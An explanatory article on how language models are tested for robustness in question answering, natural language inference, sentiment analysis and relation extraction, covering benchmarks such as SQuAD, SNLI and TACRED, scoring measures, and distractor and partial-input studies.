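# Robustness tests for language models in question answering, natural language inference, sentiment analysis and relation extraction

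## What is a robustness test, and what are the four tasks?

A robustness test checks whether a language model still answers correctly after someone changes its input in a controlled way. The tester first scores the model on a benchmark, a fixed collection of inputs with answers that people have agreed to treat as correct. This result is the clean score. The tester then alters the inputs, for instance by adding typing errors, replacing a name or inserting an extra sentence, and scores the model again. Each alteration is called a perturbation. A model is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct under changes that a competent reader would handle easily.

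Kumar and Mishra (2025) define robustness more broadly in their survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models*, as the degree to which a model's output remains "stable or correct" when a perturbation alters the input or when the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Their working definition also includes safety and fairness, which need separate tests. Stability and correctness usually coincide, but if an edit changes the right answer, a model that keeps its old output is stable but wrong.

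Researchers run these tests on two kinds of model. A fine-tuned model has been trained further on the task's training set. A prompted model is a general language model that is given the task as a written instruction, with few or no examples. Researchers built the standard datasets for the four tasks between 2011 and 2018 for fine-tuned models, and some of the scoring rules are poorly suited to prompted models.

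### The four tasks and their scores

In question answering over a text, the model receives a passage and a question and must take the answer from the passage. The best-known dataset of this kind is *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), for which crowdworkers wrote 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words from the passage. In one passage, precipitation "falls under gravity"; the question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". To answer correctly, a reader has to see that "under" expresses a cause here, not a place.

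SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the reference answers. Token F1 gives partial credit by treating the model's answer and the reference answer as bags of words and measuring their overlap. Precision P is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts, and the final score is the average over all questions.

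Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the model answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. After "the" is removed, the model's answer has four words, two of which match the reference, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that people's answers differ in the same way. Human answers reached 86.8% F1 but only 77.0% exact match, mostly because one person included a phrase that another left out. The problem is worse for prompted models, because they tend to reply in sentences. "Precipitation falls because of gravity" is a correct reply to the question above but earns an F1 of only 0.33. A perturbation that makes a model wordier can therefore lower its score without making any answer wrong, unless the tester has specified the answer format.

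Every question in the original dataset, now used as SQuAD 1.1, has an answer in the passage. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions that have none, and the combined set is SQuAD 2.0. Crowdworkers had to keep each new question on topic and make sure that the passage contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. When asked what the 1937 treaty was called, a program should abstain rather than give the plausible wrong answer, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. On questions with no answer, abstaining scores 1 and anything else scores 0 under both measures. Roughly half of the test questions have no answer, so a program that always abstains gets 48.9 F1, and testers should compare other scores with that baseline.

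Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The input is a premise and a hypothesis, and the output is one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the SNLI corpus of 570,152 such pairs. Crowdworkers were shown the caption of a photo and asked to write one new caption for each label. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," their instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction.

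Image captions cover only a narrow range of English, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated the exercise with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations and government documents. The resulting corpus, called MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. Models are scored on both corpora by accuracy, the share of items they label correctly. The correct label is the one chosen by a majority of five annotators. When Bowman and colleagues had about a tenth of SNLI relabelled, all five annotators agreed on 58.3% of those pairs, and on 2% no label got three votes. If annotators disagreed about the original pair, nobody can be sure that a small edit preserves its label.

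Sentiment classification takes a text and returns the opinion it expresses. IMDB contains whole film reviews and SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews. In both, each text is labelled positive or negative. In SemEval-2014, a shared task on restaurant and laptop reviews, the model has to give the opinion on one named aspect of the product or meal. *TextFlint*, a toolkit for robustness tests (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021), gives the example "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" with the target "burgers", where the correct output is positive. Accuracy is also the usual score for this task. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on IMDB because the two labels are equally frequent.

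Relation extraction turns text into database entries. The model receives a sentence with two names or phrases marked as subject and object, and must choose from a fixed list the relation the sentence states between them, or answer that it states none. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2017), in *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling*, introduced the standard dataset, TACRED, with 106,264 examples from news and web text. One sentence begins "Irene Morgan Kirkaldy, who was born and reared in Baltimore, lived on Long Island". With Kirkaldy as subject and Baltimore as object, the answer is "city of birth". In another, a man called Baldwin says that the chief executive of JetBlue, Dave Barger, is unavailable. With Baldwin as subject and the job title as object, the answer is "no relation", because the title is Barger's. Stanford NLP, which created the dataset, lists 41 relation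 types and now advises users to consider a later version with corrected labels.

"No relation" is the right answer for 79.5% of the examples in TACRED, so a program that never finds a relation would be 79.5% accurate. Because this makes accuracy nearly useless, the usual score is micro-F1 with "no relation" left out. Micro-F1 pools the counts over all relation types before dividing. Precision is the number of correctly predicted relations divided by the number of relations the model predicted. Recall is the number of correctly predicted relations divided by the number the annotators marked. F1 combines the two as before.

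Of 1,000 sentences in TACRED's proportions, 205 would state a relation. If a model predicts a relation for 200 sentences and gets 130 right, its precision is 65.0%, its recall 63.4% and its F1 64.2%, close to the 65.1% that the best single model of Zhang and colleagues reached in 2017. If the 70 wrong predictions all fall on sentences without a relation, the same output would score 85.5% with "no relation" counted as a label, because micro-F1 over every label equals accuracy. Excluding that label lowers the score of a program that always predicts "no relation" from 79.5% to zero.

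Papers differ, however, on whether to include the label. *KLUE* (2021), a Korean benchmark, leaves it out to avoid rewarding models that favour it, while *Knowledge-Enhanced Relation Extraction Dataset* (2022) keeps it in. The first thing to check when comparing two robustness results for relation extraction is whether both treat the label the same way.

### Four kinds of test

A label-preserving change alters the input but not the correct answer. Examples include typing errors, contractions, layout changes, reworded questions and distractors, which are added text that does not bear on the answer. For prompted models, the instruction can be changed in the same way. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, cites work by Romanou and colleagues, who attribute up to half of the variance in a model's performance to how the input is phrased. Whether a change preserves the answer has to be tested. Tran's software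 offers 68 perturbations, and he had another language model judge whether the text meant the same before and after. It judged the meaning unchanged in every case for layout changes, and in 74% of cases for word-level noise such as typing errors, synonyms and dropped small words.

A label-changing edit is a small alteration that makes a different answer correct. These edits are necessary because a model that ignores its input, such as a sentiment classifier that always returns "positive", passes every label-preserving test because its answer never changes. A contrast set consists of a test item and several minimal edits of it written by experts, most of which change the label.

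Many of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 work like label-changing edits. In a sample of 100, Rajpurkar and colleagues attributed 21% to a replaced name, number or date, 20% to an antonym and 9% to a negation. For example, one passage gives a sea-level projection from a third assessment report, and the question is about the fourth. The researchers also compared these hand-written questions with questions a program had made unanswerable by swapping entities and antonyms. Automatic edits like these take little work, but they can make a test much easier than it looks. The best of the three models tested scored 89.6 F1 when the unanswerable questions came from the program and 67.6 when they came from people, even though it had trained on the matching kind each time.

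An adversarial search uses the model's own responses to choose edits to the input. A program tries a change, checks whether the model's confidence in the right answer has fallen, and continues until the answer flips or the search budget runs out. The toolkit of Gui and colleagues separates these attacks from fixed transformations because a fixed transformation never needs to query the model. Some attacks also need the model's parameters or internal scores, which Kumar and Mishra call white-box access, while black-box attacks use only inputs and outputs. Adversarial searches make models harder to compare because each model is tested on a different set of edited inputs, and a low score reflects the attacker's effort as well as the model's weakness.

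A distribution shift test takes the whole test set from a different source, topic or style than the training data, without altering individual items. MNLI includes such a test. Its training set covers five of its ten genres, the "matched" test items come from those five, and the "mismatched" items come from the other five. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, a strong neural network in 2017, on MNLI and measured 72.3% accuracy on matched items and 72.1% on mismatched ones. The same trained model scored only 60.7% on SNLI, where a copy trained on SNLI scored 86.7%. Accuracy therefore barely changed on new genres from the same collection effort but fell sharply on a different corpus, so a test set labelled "mismatched" isn't necessarily hard. Distribution shift is also harder to test with prompted models, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained.

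What a tester may safely change depends on the task.

| Task | The answer should stay the same if the tester… | The answer can change if the tester… |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | adds a sentence on another matter; moves the sentence that holds the answer; rewords the question | replaces a name, date or number in the question; turns a word of the question into its opposite |
| Natural language inference | makes a typing error; contracts "is not" to "isn't" | replaces one content word; adds a negation; adds a detail to the hypothesis |
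| Sentiment classification | adds a plot summary; renames an actor; reverses the opinion on an aspect other than the target | reverses the opinion on the target; adds or removes a negation |
| Relation extraction | replaces a name with another of the same type; reorders the clauses; inserts a clause on another matter | rewrites the words that link subject and object; exchanges the two roles |

In question answering, adding a sentence to the passage usually leaves the correct answer unchanged, as long as the sentence does not supply a second answer. Adding information to the hypothesis of an NLI pair, however, may well change the label. A premise stating only that a man loves the sea entails "He loves the sea" but not "He, who was born in China, loves the sea". Substituting a synonym can also change an NLI label. Sentiment tests can usually treat "loves" and "likes" as interchangeable, but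 a premise with "likes" does not entail a hypothesis with "loves".

Replacing a single word often determines an NLI label, but sometimes it leaves the label open to dispute. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific Ocean and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event and are neutral if they describe different events. SNLI largely avoids this problem by tying both sentences to one scene, and anyone who edits its items has to keep to that assumption.

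Changing the names is less likely to change the correct answer in relation extraction. If another woman's name replaces Kirkaldy's and Cleveland replaces Baltimore, the sentence still states a city of birth. A model whose answer changes has been relying on what it associates with the names, a failure known as entity bias. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by replacing each name with a marker of its type before giving the sentence to the model. In sentiment classification, the choice of words to edit matters most. "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries" keeps the opinion of the burgers positive, while "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" makes it negative.

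### Measures of robustness

The simplest measure is the absolute drop, which is the clean score minus the score after the change. The relative drop divides that difference by the clean score. The two can rank models differently. A fall from 90% to 72% is 18 points, or 20% of the clean score, while a fall from 60% to 45% is only 15 points but 25% of the clean score. Neither measure corrects for guessing. On a balanced two-label sentiment test, a fall from 90% to 50% removes all of the model's ability beyond chance, yet the relative drop is only 44%. The same relative drop on TACRED, where the chance score is near zero, would leave much of the ability in place, so relative drops from different tasks should not be ranked together.

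Both drops compare averages, so they don't show which items a model gets right. Two other measures score each item separately. Consistency is the share of items on which the model gives the same answer to all label-preserving variants, whether or not that answer is right. Worst-case accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of items on which the model gets every variant right. Because each variant can have its own correct answer, worst-case accuracy also works for label-changing edits, where consistency makes no sense.

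Suppose two models answer 100 items, each in five variants. Model A gets 80 items right in every variant and the other 20 wrong in every variant. Model B gets each item wrong in exactly one variant, with these errors spread evenly over the five variants. Both models score 80% on each variant, so their absolute and relative drops are zero. Worst-case accuracy is 80% for A and 0% for B. Consistency is at least 80% for A and 0% for B. A's consistency reaches 100% if it gives the same wrong answer to all five variants of each item it misses.

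These are the two extremes that an 80% average allows. With k variants per item and an average accuracy of a, worst-case accuracy is at most a and at least 1 − k(1 − a), or zero if that is negative. If a model's errors were random and independent, five variants at 80% would give a worst-case accuracy of 0.8 to the fifth power, about 33%. With an average of 95%, worst-case accuracy can be anywhere from 75% to 95% over five variants, and from 50% to 95% over ten. A worst-case figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of variants.

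Whether B is worse than A depends on how the model is used. If a user asks each question once, in a randomly chosen wording, both models are right 80% of the time. If a user asks every question in all five variants and takes the majority answer, B is right 100% of the time and A is still right 80% of the time. B is the worse choice when an opponent picks the wording, or when two users with the same case must receive the same answer.

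A pattern close to model B's occurs in practice. Tran previewed results from an unfinished study on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test outside the four tasks. One of his perturbations replaces a word in the question with one that people easily confuse with it. On every model he tried, average accuracy hardly changed, but around fifty answers changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

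## How is question answering over a text tested?

Most robustness tests for question answering change the passage but keep the question and the correct answer. The best-known one comes from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), which adds a single sentence to the end of a SQuAD passage. The sentence looks like an answer to the question but isn't one, so a careful reader should answer as before.

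### A sentence that resembles the answer

Their method, AddSent, combines a program with crowdworkers:

1. The program alters the question so that a statement built from it cannot answer the original. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
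2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and gave each a fixed fake answer, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement. Three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.
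5. The program appends each remaining version to the passage in turn, runs the model, and keeps the version that produces the worst answer.

One passage says John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. BiDAF, a neural network of the time, correctly answered "John Elway". Then the program added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, and BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean".

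Jia and Liang used AddSent to test sixteen published models on 1,000 SQuAD questions. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. ReasoNet, which had the highest F1 without AddSent, fell from 81.1 to 39.4. Mnemonic Reader had the highest F1 with AddSent, at 46.6, down from 78.5.

Some of this loss comes from choosing the worst of up to five sentences. A variant called AddOneSent adds one approved sentence at random, without querying the model. The sixteen models averaged 46.6 F1 on it, so 29 of the 39 lost points required no targeting. Picking the worst case also lowers human scores. Crowdworkers scored 92.6 F1 on the original passages, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent. If five groups of people each answer one version of a question, someone will probably make a mistake, even if the added sentence misleads no one. AddOneSent therefore compares people and models more fairly.

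Another variant, AddAny, adds text that doesn't have to make sense. It starts with ten random common words and replaces them one at a time. For each replacement, it tries another twenty common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever one most lowers the model's expected F1. This can take thousands of queries per question and requires access to the probability the model assigns to each answer. AddAny cut the average F1 of four models to 6.7. When it could add only common words, the average was 46.1, so much of AddAny's effect came from the words of the question.

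AddAny's nonsense word strings work mainly against the model they were built for. Strings that cut BiDAF to 4.8 F1 left another model, Match-LSTM, at 58.4. AddSent's sentences transfer much better. Match-LSTM scored 32.7 on sentences chosen against BiDAF, not far above the 27.3 it scored on sentences chosen against itself. This suggests that AddSent exposes a weakness the models share.

That weakness seems to be a reliance on word matching. When AddSent turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the model took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People did so in 27.3% of their errors. The models seem to have found the text that shared the most words with the question and returned a phrase of the right type from it. BiDAF's results fit this explanation. Of the questions it still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0%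 of the questions it no longer got right. It also did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves the added sentence with few of the question's words.

Jia and Liang call this fault overstability, because the models were not sensitive enough to their input: replacing ABC with NBC and "domestic" with "foreign" made no difference to them. An image classifier that changes its answer because of invisible noise has the opposite fault. Although AddSent preserves the correct answer, it therefore tests for the same weakness as an edit that changes the label. Jia and Liang also checked whether the added sentences were fair. Of the 100 they read that had fooled BiDAF, only one could count as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

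Training on the attack helped only against that exact attack. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with an uncorrected AddSent sentence for each training example, and its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they changed the fake answers and put the added sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 of a model trained without such sentences. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the original fake answers, such as "Jeff Dean". According to *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019), a later version, AddSent-Diverse, varies the added sentences to keep models from learning such clues.

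More general training did not solve the problem either. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports results for BERT, a pretrained language model, trained with perturbations computed from its own gradients. The version with the highest clean score also had the highest AddSent score, but mostly because of that higher clean score. All of these AddSent results are from 2017 to 2019 and concern fine-tuned models.

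### Leaving out the question or the passage

A model could also score well by using only the passage or only the question. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested this with two partial-input baselines. For the passage-only baseline, they gave each passage a random question but kept the original answer. For the question-only baseline, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. They then trained ordinary reading models on the altered data.

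| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN news articles (accuracy) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What (accuracy) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, missing names (accuracy) | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, missing prepositions (accuracy) | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |

The datasets below SQuAD in the table are fill-in-the-blank tests, where the model chooses the missing word from a list of candidates, so guessing explains part of their partial-input scores. Who-did-What has 3.5 candidates per question on average, so a random guess is right about 30% of the time. The Children's Book Test has ten candidates, so the score of 50.6% without the story is five times the chance rate. When the missing word was a preposition, a weaker model did slightly better without the story than with it. In CNN, neutral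 markers replace all names, and Kaushik and Lipton think this is why partial input reveals less about the answer there than in Who-did-What.

SQuAD did very well on this test, yet models trained on it failed AddSent. These results are compatible because a partial-input baseline detects only shortcuts that work with half of the input, and matching the words of a question to the words of a passage requires both halves. A low partial-input score therefore shows that the model uses both the question and the passage, but not that it compares their meanings.

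Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, found that automated systems scored well above chance on multiple-choice reading tests when given only part of the passage or none of it, and attributed this to world knowledge. A prompted model could do the same, since its training data may have included the source of the passage. Running it on the questions alone gives a rough idea of how much it can answer from memory.

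### Questions without an answer

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in the passage, so a model trained on it can always return its best match, however weak. SQuAD 2.0 adds unanswerable questions, which test whether a model can recognize that its best match is not an answer. Many of these questions rely on the same edits as AddSent, but in the question instead of the passage. Of 100 AddSent sentences that made BiDAF answer incorrectly, 75 contained a changed name, 33 an antonym and 17 a changed number or date. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* describes both datasets as tests of overconfidence.

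AddSent and SQuAD 2.0 reward different behaviour. In AddSent, the passage still contains the right answer, and the model has to choose it over the fake one. On the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, the model has to reject the best match in the passage and abstain. A model that abstains too readily scores higher on these questions and lower on the answerable ones, so testers should report the two groups separately.

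Prompted models have had difficulty abstaining. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) tested 22 of them on 442 questions in the SQuAD 2.0 format, with instructions to reply "unanswerable" if the passage contained no answer. That was the correct reply to 226 questions, so a program that always abstains would score 51.1%. Eight models scored below that, even though the passages were unaltered. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 51.6% and GPT-4o 80.1%. On a companion set of 234 questions that all had answers, the same two models scored 91.0% and 93.2%. The sets contain different questions, so the gap only roughly measures how much harder the task becomes when abstaining is an option.

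Wu and colleagues counted a reply from these models as correct if it contained a reference answer anywhere. For an unanswerable question, the reply had to contain a phrase such as "I cannot answer this question". This rule, which they used instead of F1, doesn't penalize a model for replying in full sentences, but it also accepts a reply that lists several candidate answers if one of them is correct.

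### Natural edits to the passage

AddSent tests models on text written to mislead them, while Wu and colleagues tested them on passages that had changed for ordinary reasons. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, whose editors keep revising them. The researchers compared consecutive revisions of each article in the test data and collected the paragraphs that had changed. When the older version of a paragraph matched a benchmark passage, they substituted the newer one, as long as it still contained the reference answers to at least one question. They did this for nine datasets and tested 42 models in total.

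Ordinary edits lowered scores very little. Sixteen fine-tuned models lost at most 1.0% of their F1 on SQuAD 1.1 and at most 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. On SQuAD 2.0, their scores fell by 1.4% to 3.1% on answerable questions and changed by −0.6% to +1.7% on unanswerable ones, which suggests that some models abstained slightly more often after an edit. The scores of most prompted models tested on the full sets also changed by about 1% or less. The exception was Falcon-7B, which lost 5.4% on SQuAD 2.0.

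The average does not show some failures. Annotators examined 210 cases in which an edit had turned a correct answer into a wrong one for at least one fine-tuned model. They sorted the edits by purpose, such as copy editing, adding content or vandalism, and found about the same mixture as in cases where every model stayed right. Some well-meant improvements caused errors, and some vandalism helped. The location of the edit did seem to matter. For answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the failures but in 71.5% of the cases where all models stayed right.

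An edit can also create a distractor by accident. For a passage on University of Chicago graduates, one question is which chief executive of Goldman Sachs studied there, and the answer is Jon Corzine. A Wikipedia editor added about ten more business leaders to the list, including a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs who now runs another firm. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B then changed their answers from Corzine to him. The addition closely resembles an AddSent distractor because the company and job title nearly match those in the question.

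People could still answer 86% of the 210 questions using the edited passages, so about one failure in seven came from an edit that made the question unanswerable rather than from the model.

Wu and colleagues then selected harder sets from the fine-tuned models' failures, swapping the older and newer versions when the older one caused more errors. Prompted models' scores fell much more on these sets. On the questions in the SQuAD 1.1 format, GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9% and Llama 3.1 8B from 87.6% to 73.9%. The selection used no prompted models, so some of the difficulty must be common to both kinds of model. But selecting questions that models got wrong also brings in spoiled questions. If one question in seven is spoiled here too, a perfect reader could lose up to 14 points, so GPT-4o's loss of 7 points would be weak evidence that it misread the text.

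The loss was larger on several harder datasets, where examples were not selected because models had failed on them. Thirteen prompted models lost an average of 3.9% on yes/no questions (BoolQ), 4.7% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 11% to 13% on three sets of questions that people wrote to make earlier models fail. On DROP, which involves counting and arithmetic, they lost 22.2%. I expect some of the DROP loss comes from the test itself, because editing one number can change the correct total even if the old total still appears in the text.

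### Distractors in prompted and reasoning models

Prompted models often receive more text than they need, for example when a search engine supplies the passages. Studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore add whole documents or longer passages, and the results depend heavily on where the added text comes from.

In HotpotQA, the irrelevant text is part of the dataset. Most questions come with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, only a few of which are needed for the answer. *Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 first with only the sentences that contain the evidence and then with all of the paragraphs. F1 fell by 17 to 21 points across the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The drop isn't due only to the irrelevant paragraphs, because the relevant ones also contain sentences that aren't evidence.

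Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared three kinds of distractor on seven reasoning models, which are models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They added a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a text that a language model had written to go with the question. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, has eleven datasets, of which three test question answering with supplied documents. These are the scores on one of them, MuSiQue, whose questions need several facts:

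| Model | No distractor | Random document | Unrelated chat | Text written for the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 60.4 | 16.2 |
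| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 8.1 |

Adding unrelated text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about two points and most other models' scores by around ten. Distractors written for the question did far more harm and changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score without distractors but fell well behind DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b with them. The pattern was different on SealQA, where the same kind of distractor lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by less than two points and gpt-oss-120b's from 60.4 to 37.6.

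The written distractors need a closer check than the random ones. Jia and Liang had people remove any sentence that conflicted with the correct answer. The filter Lee and colleagues describe instead removes distractors that help the model. If a remaining distractor states a false answer as fact, the test measures how the model handles conflicting sources rather than whether it ignores irrelevant material.

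The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is the fall in a harmonic mean over all eleven datasets, including tool use and alignment, so it does not measure question answering alone. A harmonic mean falls steeply when one score approaches zero, and the model with this drop, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, scored 0.8% on one tool-use test. Its average over the three question-answering datasets still fell by 67%, from 56.3 to 18.4.

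In *Breaking Focus*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for distractors that cause models to answer incorrectly. Their tests are multiple-choice questions without a passage, so they measure resistance to irrelevant text but not reading comprehension. For each wrong option, a language model adds context to the question to make that option more tempting. The model under test then answers each version several times, and the search continues from the versions that caused the most errors. Additions are discarded if they make the question too long or, according to an automatic check, change its meaning.

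On commonsense questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 27.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 87.3% to 34.5%, and that of o1-mini, a reasoning model, from 85.6% to 29.6%. The losses on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, were smaller, at 32, 23 and 35 points. The added length explains little of the drop. Averaged over seven models and a sample from four datasets, accuracy was 84.3% on the original questions, 75.7% on versions that were merely longer, 77.4% with distractors written in a single attempt, and 32.3% with distractors found by the search. The last figure comes from questions selected because the search had succeeded. On 59% of randomly chosen questions, the search found a distractor that made the model answer incorrectly on every attempt.

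### Do more reasoning and training help?

Longer reasoning did not protect the models from distractors. Lee and colleagues found that as distractors more closely resembled the question, the models wrote longer chains of reasoning and were right less often. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the extra steps probably came from working through plausible material rather than from the amount of text. The additional reasoning may not have caused the errors, since confusing items could produce both. Giving the models tools, such as a search function, raised their scores on clean inputs but lowered them when distractors were present. Huang and colleagues also found no clear advantage for reasoning. Averaged over the four datasets, the reasoning model o1-mini lost 41 points, while GPT-4o lost 44 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 32.

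In Huang and colleagues' experiments, instructions to ignore irrelevant text changed accuracy by only −1.3 to +2.6 points. Training had more effect, at least on the distractors it was designed for. Huang and colleagues collected about 1,200 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, used some to train three small models to prefer the right one, and kept the rest for testing. Phi-3.5-mini rose from 19.5% to 68.0% on the altered questions, above GPT-4o's 56.8%. However, the training and test questions came from the same search, so the gains may not extend to other distractors. BiDAF's gains from training also looked impressive until Jia and Liang moved the added sentence and changed the fake answers.

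Lee and colleagues tried several kinds of training on a separate dataset with distractors. Fine-tuning on example answers usually made the models worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, worked better. An extra reward for picking out the useful passage improved results further on average over the eleven datasets, but its benefit for question answering alone is less certain. On MuSiQue with distractors written for the question, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 8.1 to 34.3 with the answer reward alone and to 30.3 with the extra reward. Qwen3-4B rose from 17.5 to 22.4 with the answer reward alone and to 20.5 with the extra reward, both far below the 60.4 it scored with a random document and no training.

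Barati and colleagues removed the distractors before the model answered. They trained one Llama model to choose the paragraphs, another to choose the sentences, and a third to answer from what was left. Paragraph selection reached 98.2 F1 and sentence selection 89.6, and the best complete system scored 89.0 F1 on the answers. In this experiment, the evidence was among ten supplied paragraphs. The experiment did not test searching a larger collection, where the evidence may be missing.

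The newest models in these four studies date from 2025. None of them covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, all announced in September 2026. The test with Wikipedia edits included no reasoning models.

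## How is natural language inference tested?

A model that sees only the hypothesis of an NLI item should do no better than guessing, because nobody can tell whether a photo shows "animals outdoors" without seeing the photo or its caption. The two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, fail this check far more clearly than SQuAD did when Kaushik and Lipton hid its questions or passages.

### What the hypothesis gives away

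A hypothesis-only baseline is a partial-input baseline that never sees the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, built one from fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used InferSent, a recurrent neural network. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

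| Hypothesis-only model | SNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| fastText | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| InferSent | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| RoBERTa | 71.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |

The MNLI scores for InferSent and RoBERTa come from the development sets, so they aren't strictly comparable with fastText's. On SNLI, all three models were evaluated on the same test set, and the stronger models predicted labels from the hypothesis alone more accurately. A hypothesis-only score is therefore a lower bound on how accurately labels can be predicted from the hypotheses.

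The cues come from the habits of the crowdworkers, who had to write one sentence per label for every premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that workers often wrote an entailment by making the premise vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or an exact number to "some" or "at least". For a neutral sentence, they added an adjective or a reason. For a contradiction, they added a negation or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out nearly any activity. In one SNLI premise, a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailment mentions "at least three people", the neutral sentence adds that she is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction says that she is not taking money for them.

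SNLI's instructions to annotators probably encouraged some of these word patterns. They gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sample entailment for a premise about two dogs running through a field, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the dataset. "Cat" is associated with contradiction, presumably because so many of the captioned photos show dogs.

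To measure how well a single word predicts a label, Poliak and colleagues computed p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w), the share of word w's occurrences that fall under label l. An uninformative word would score about 0.33 for each of the three labels. In SNLI, "sleeping" scores 0.88 for contradiction over 108 occurrences, "Nobody" scores 1.00 over 52, and "tall" scores 0.93 for neutral over 44. None of these words is common enough to explain the baseline's success on its own. Sentence length also helps predict the label, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

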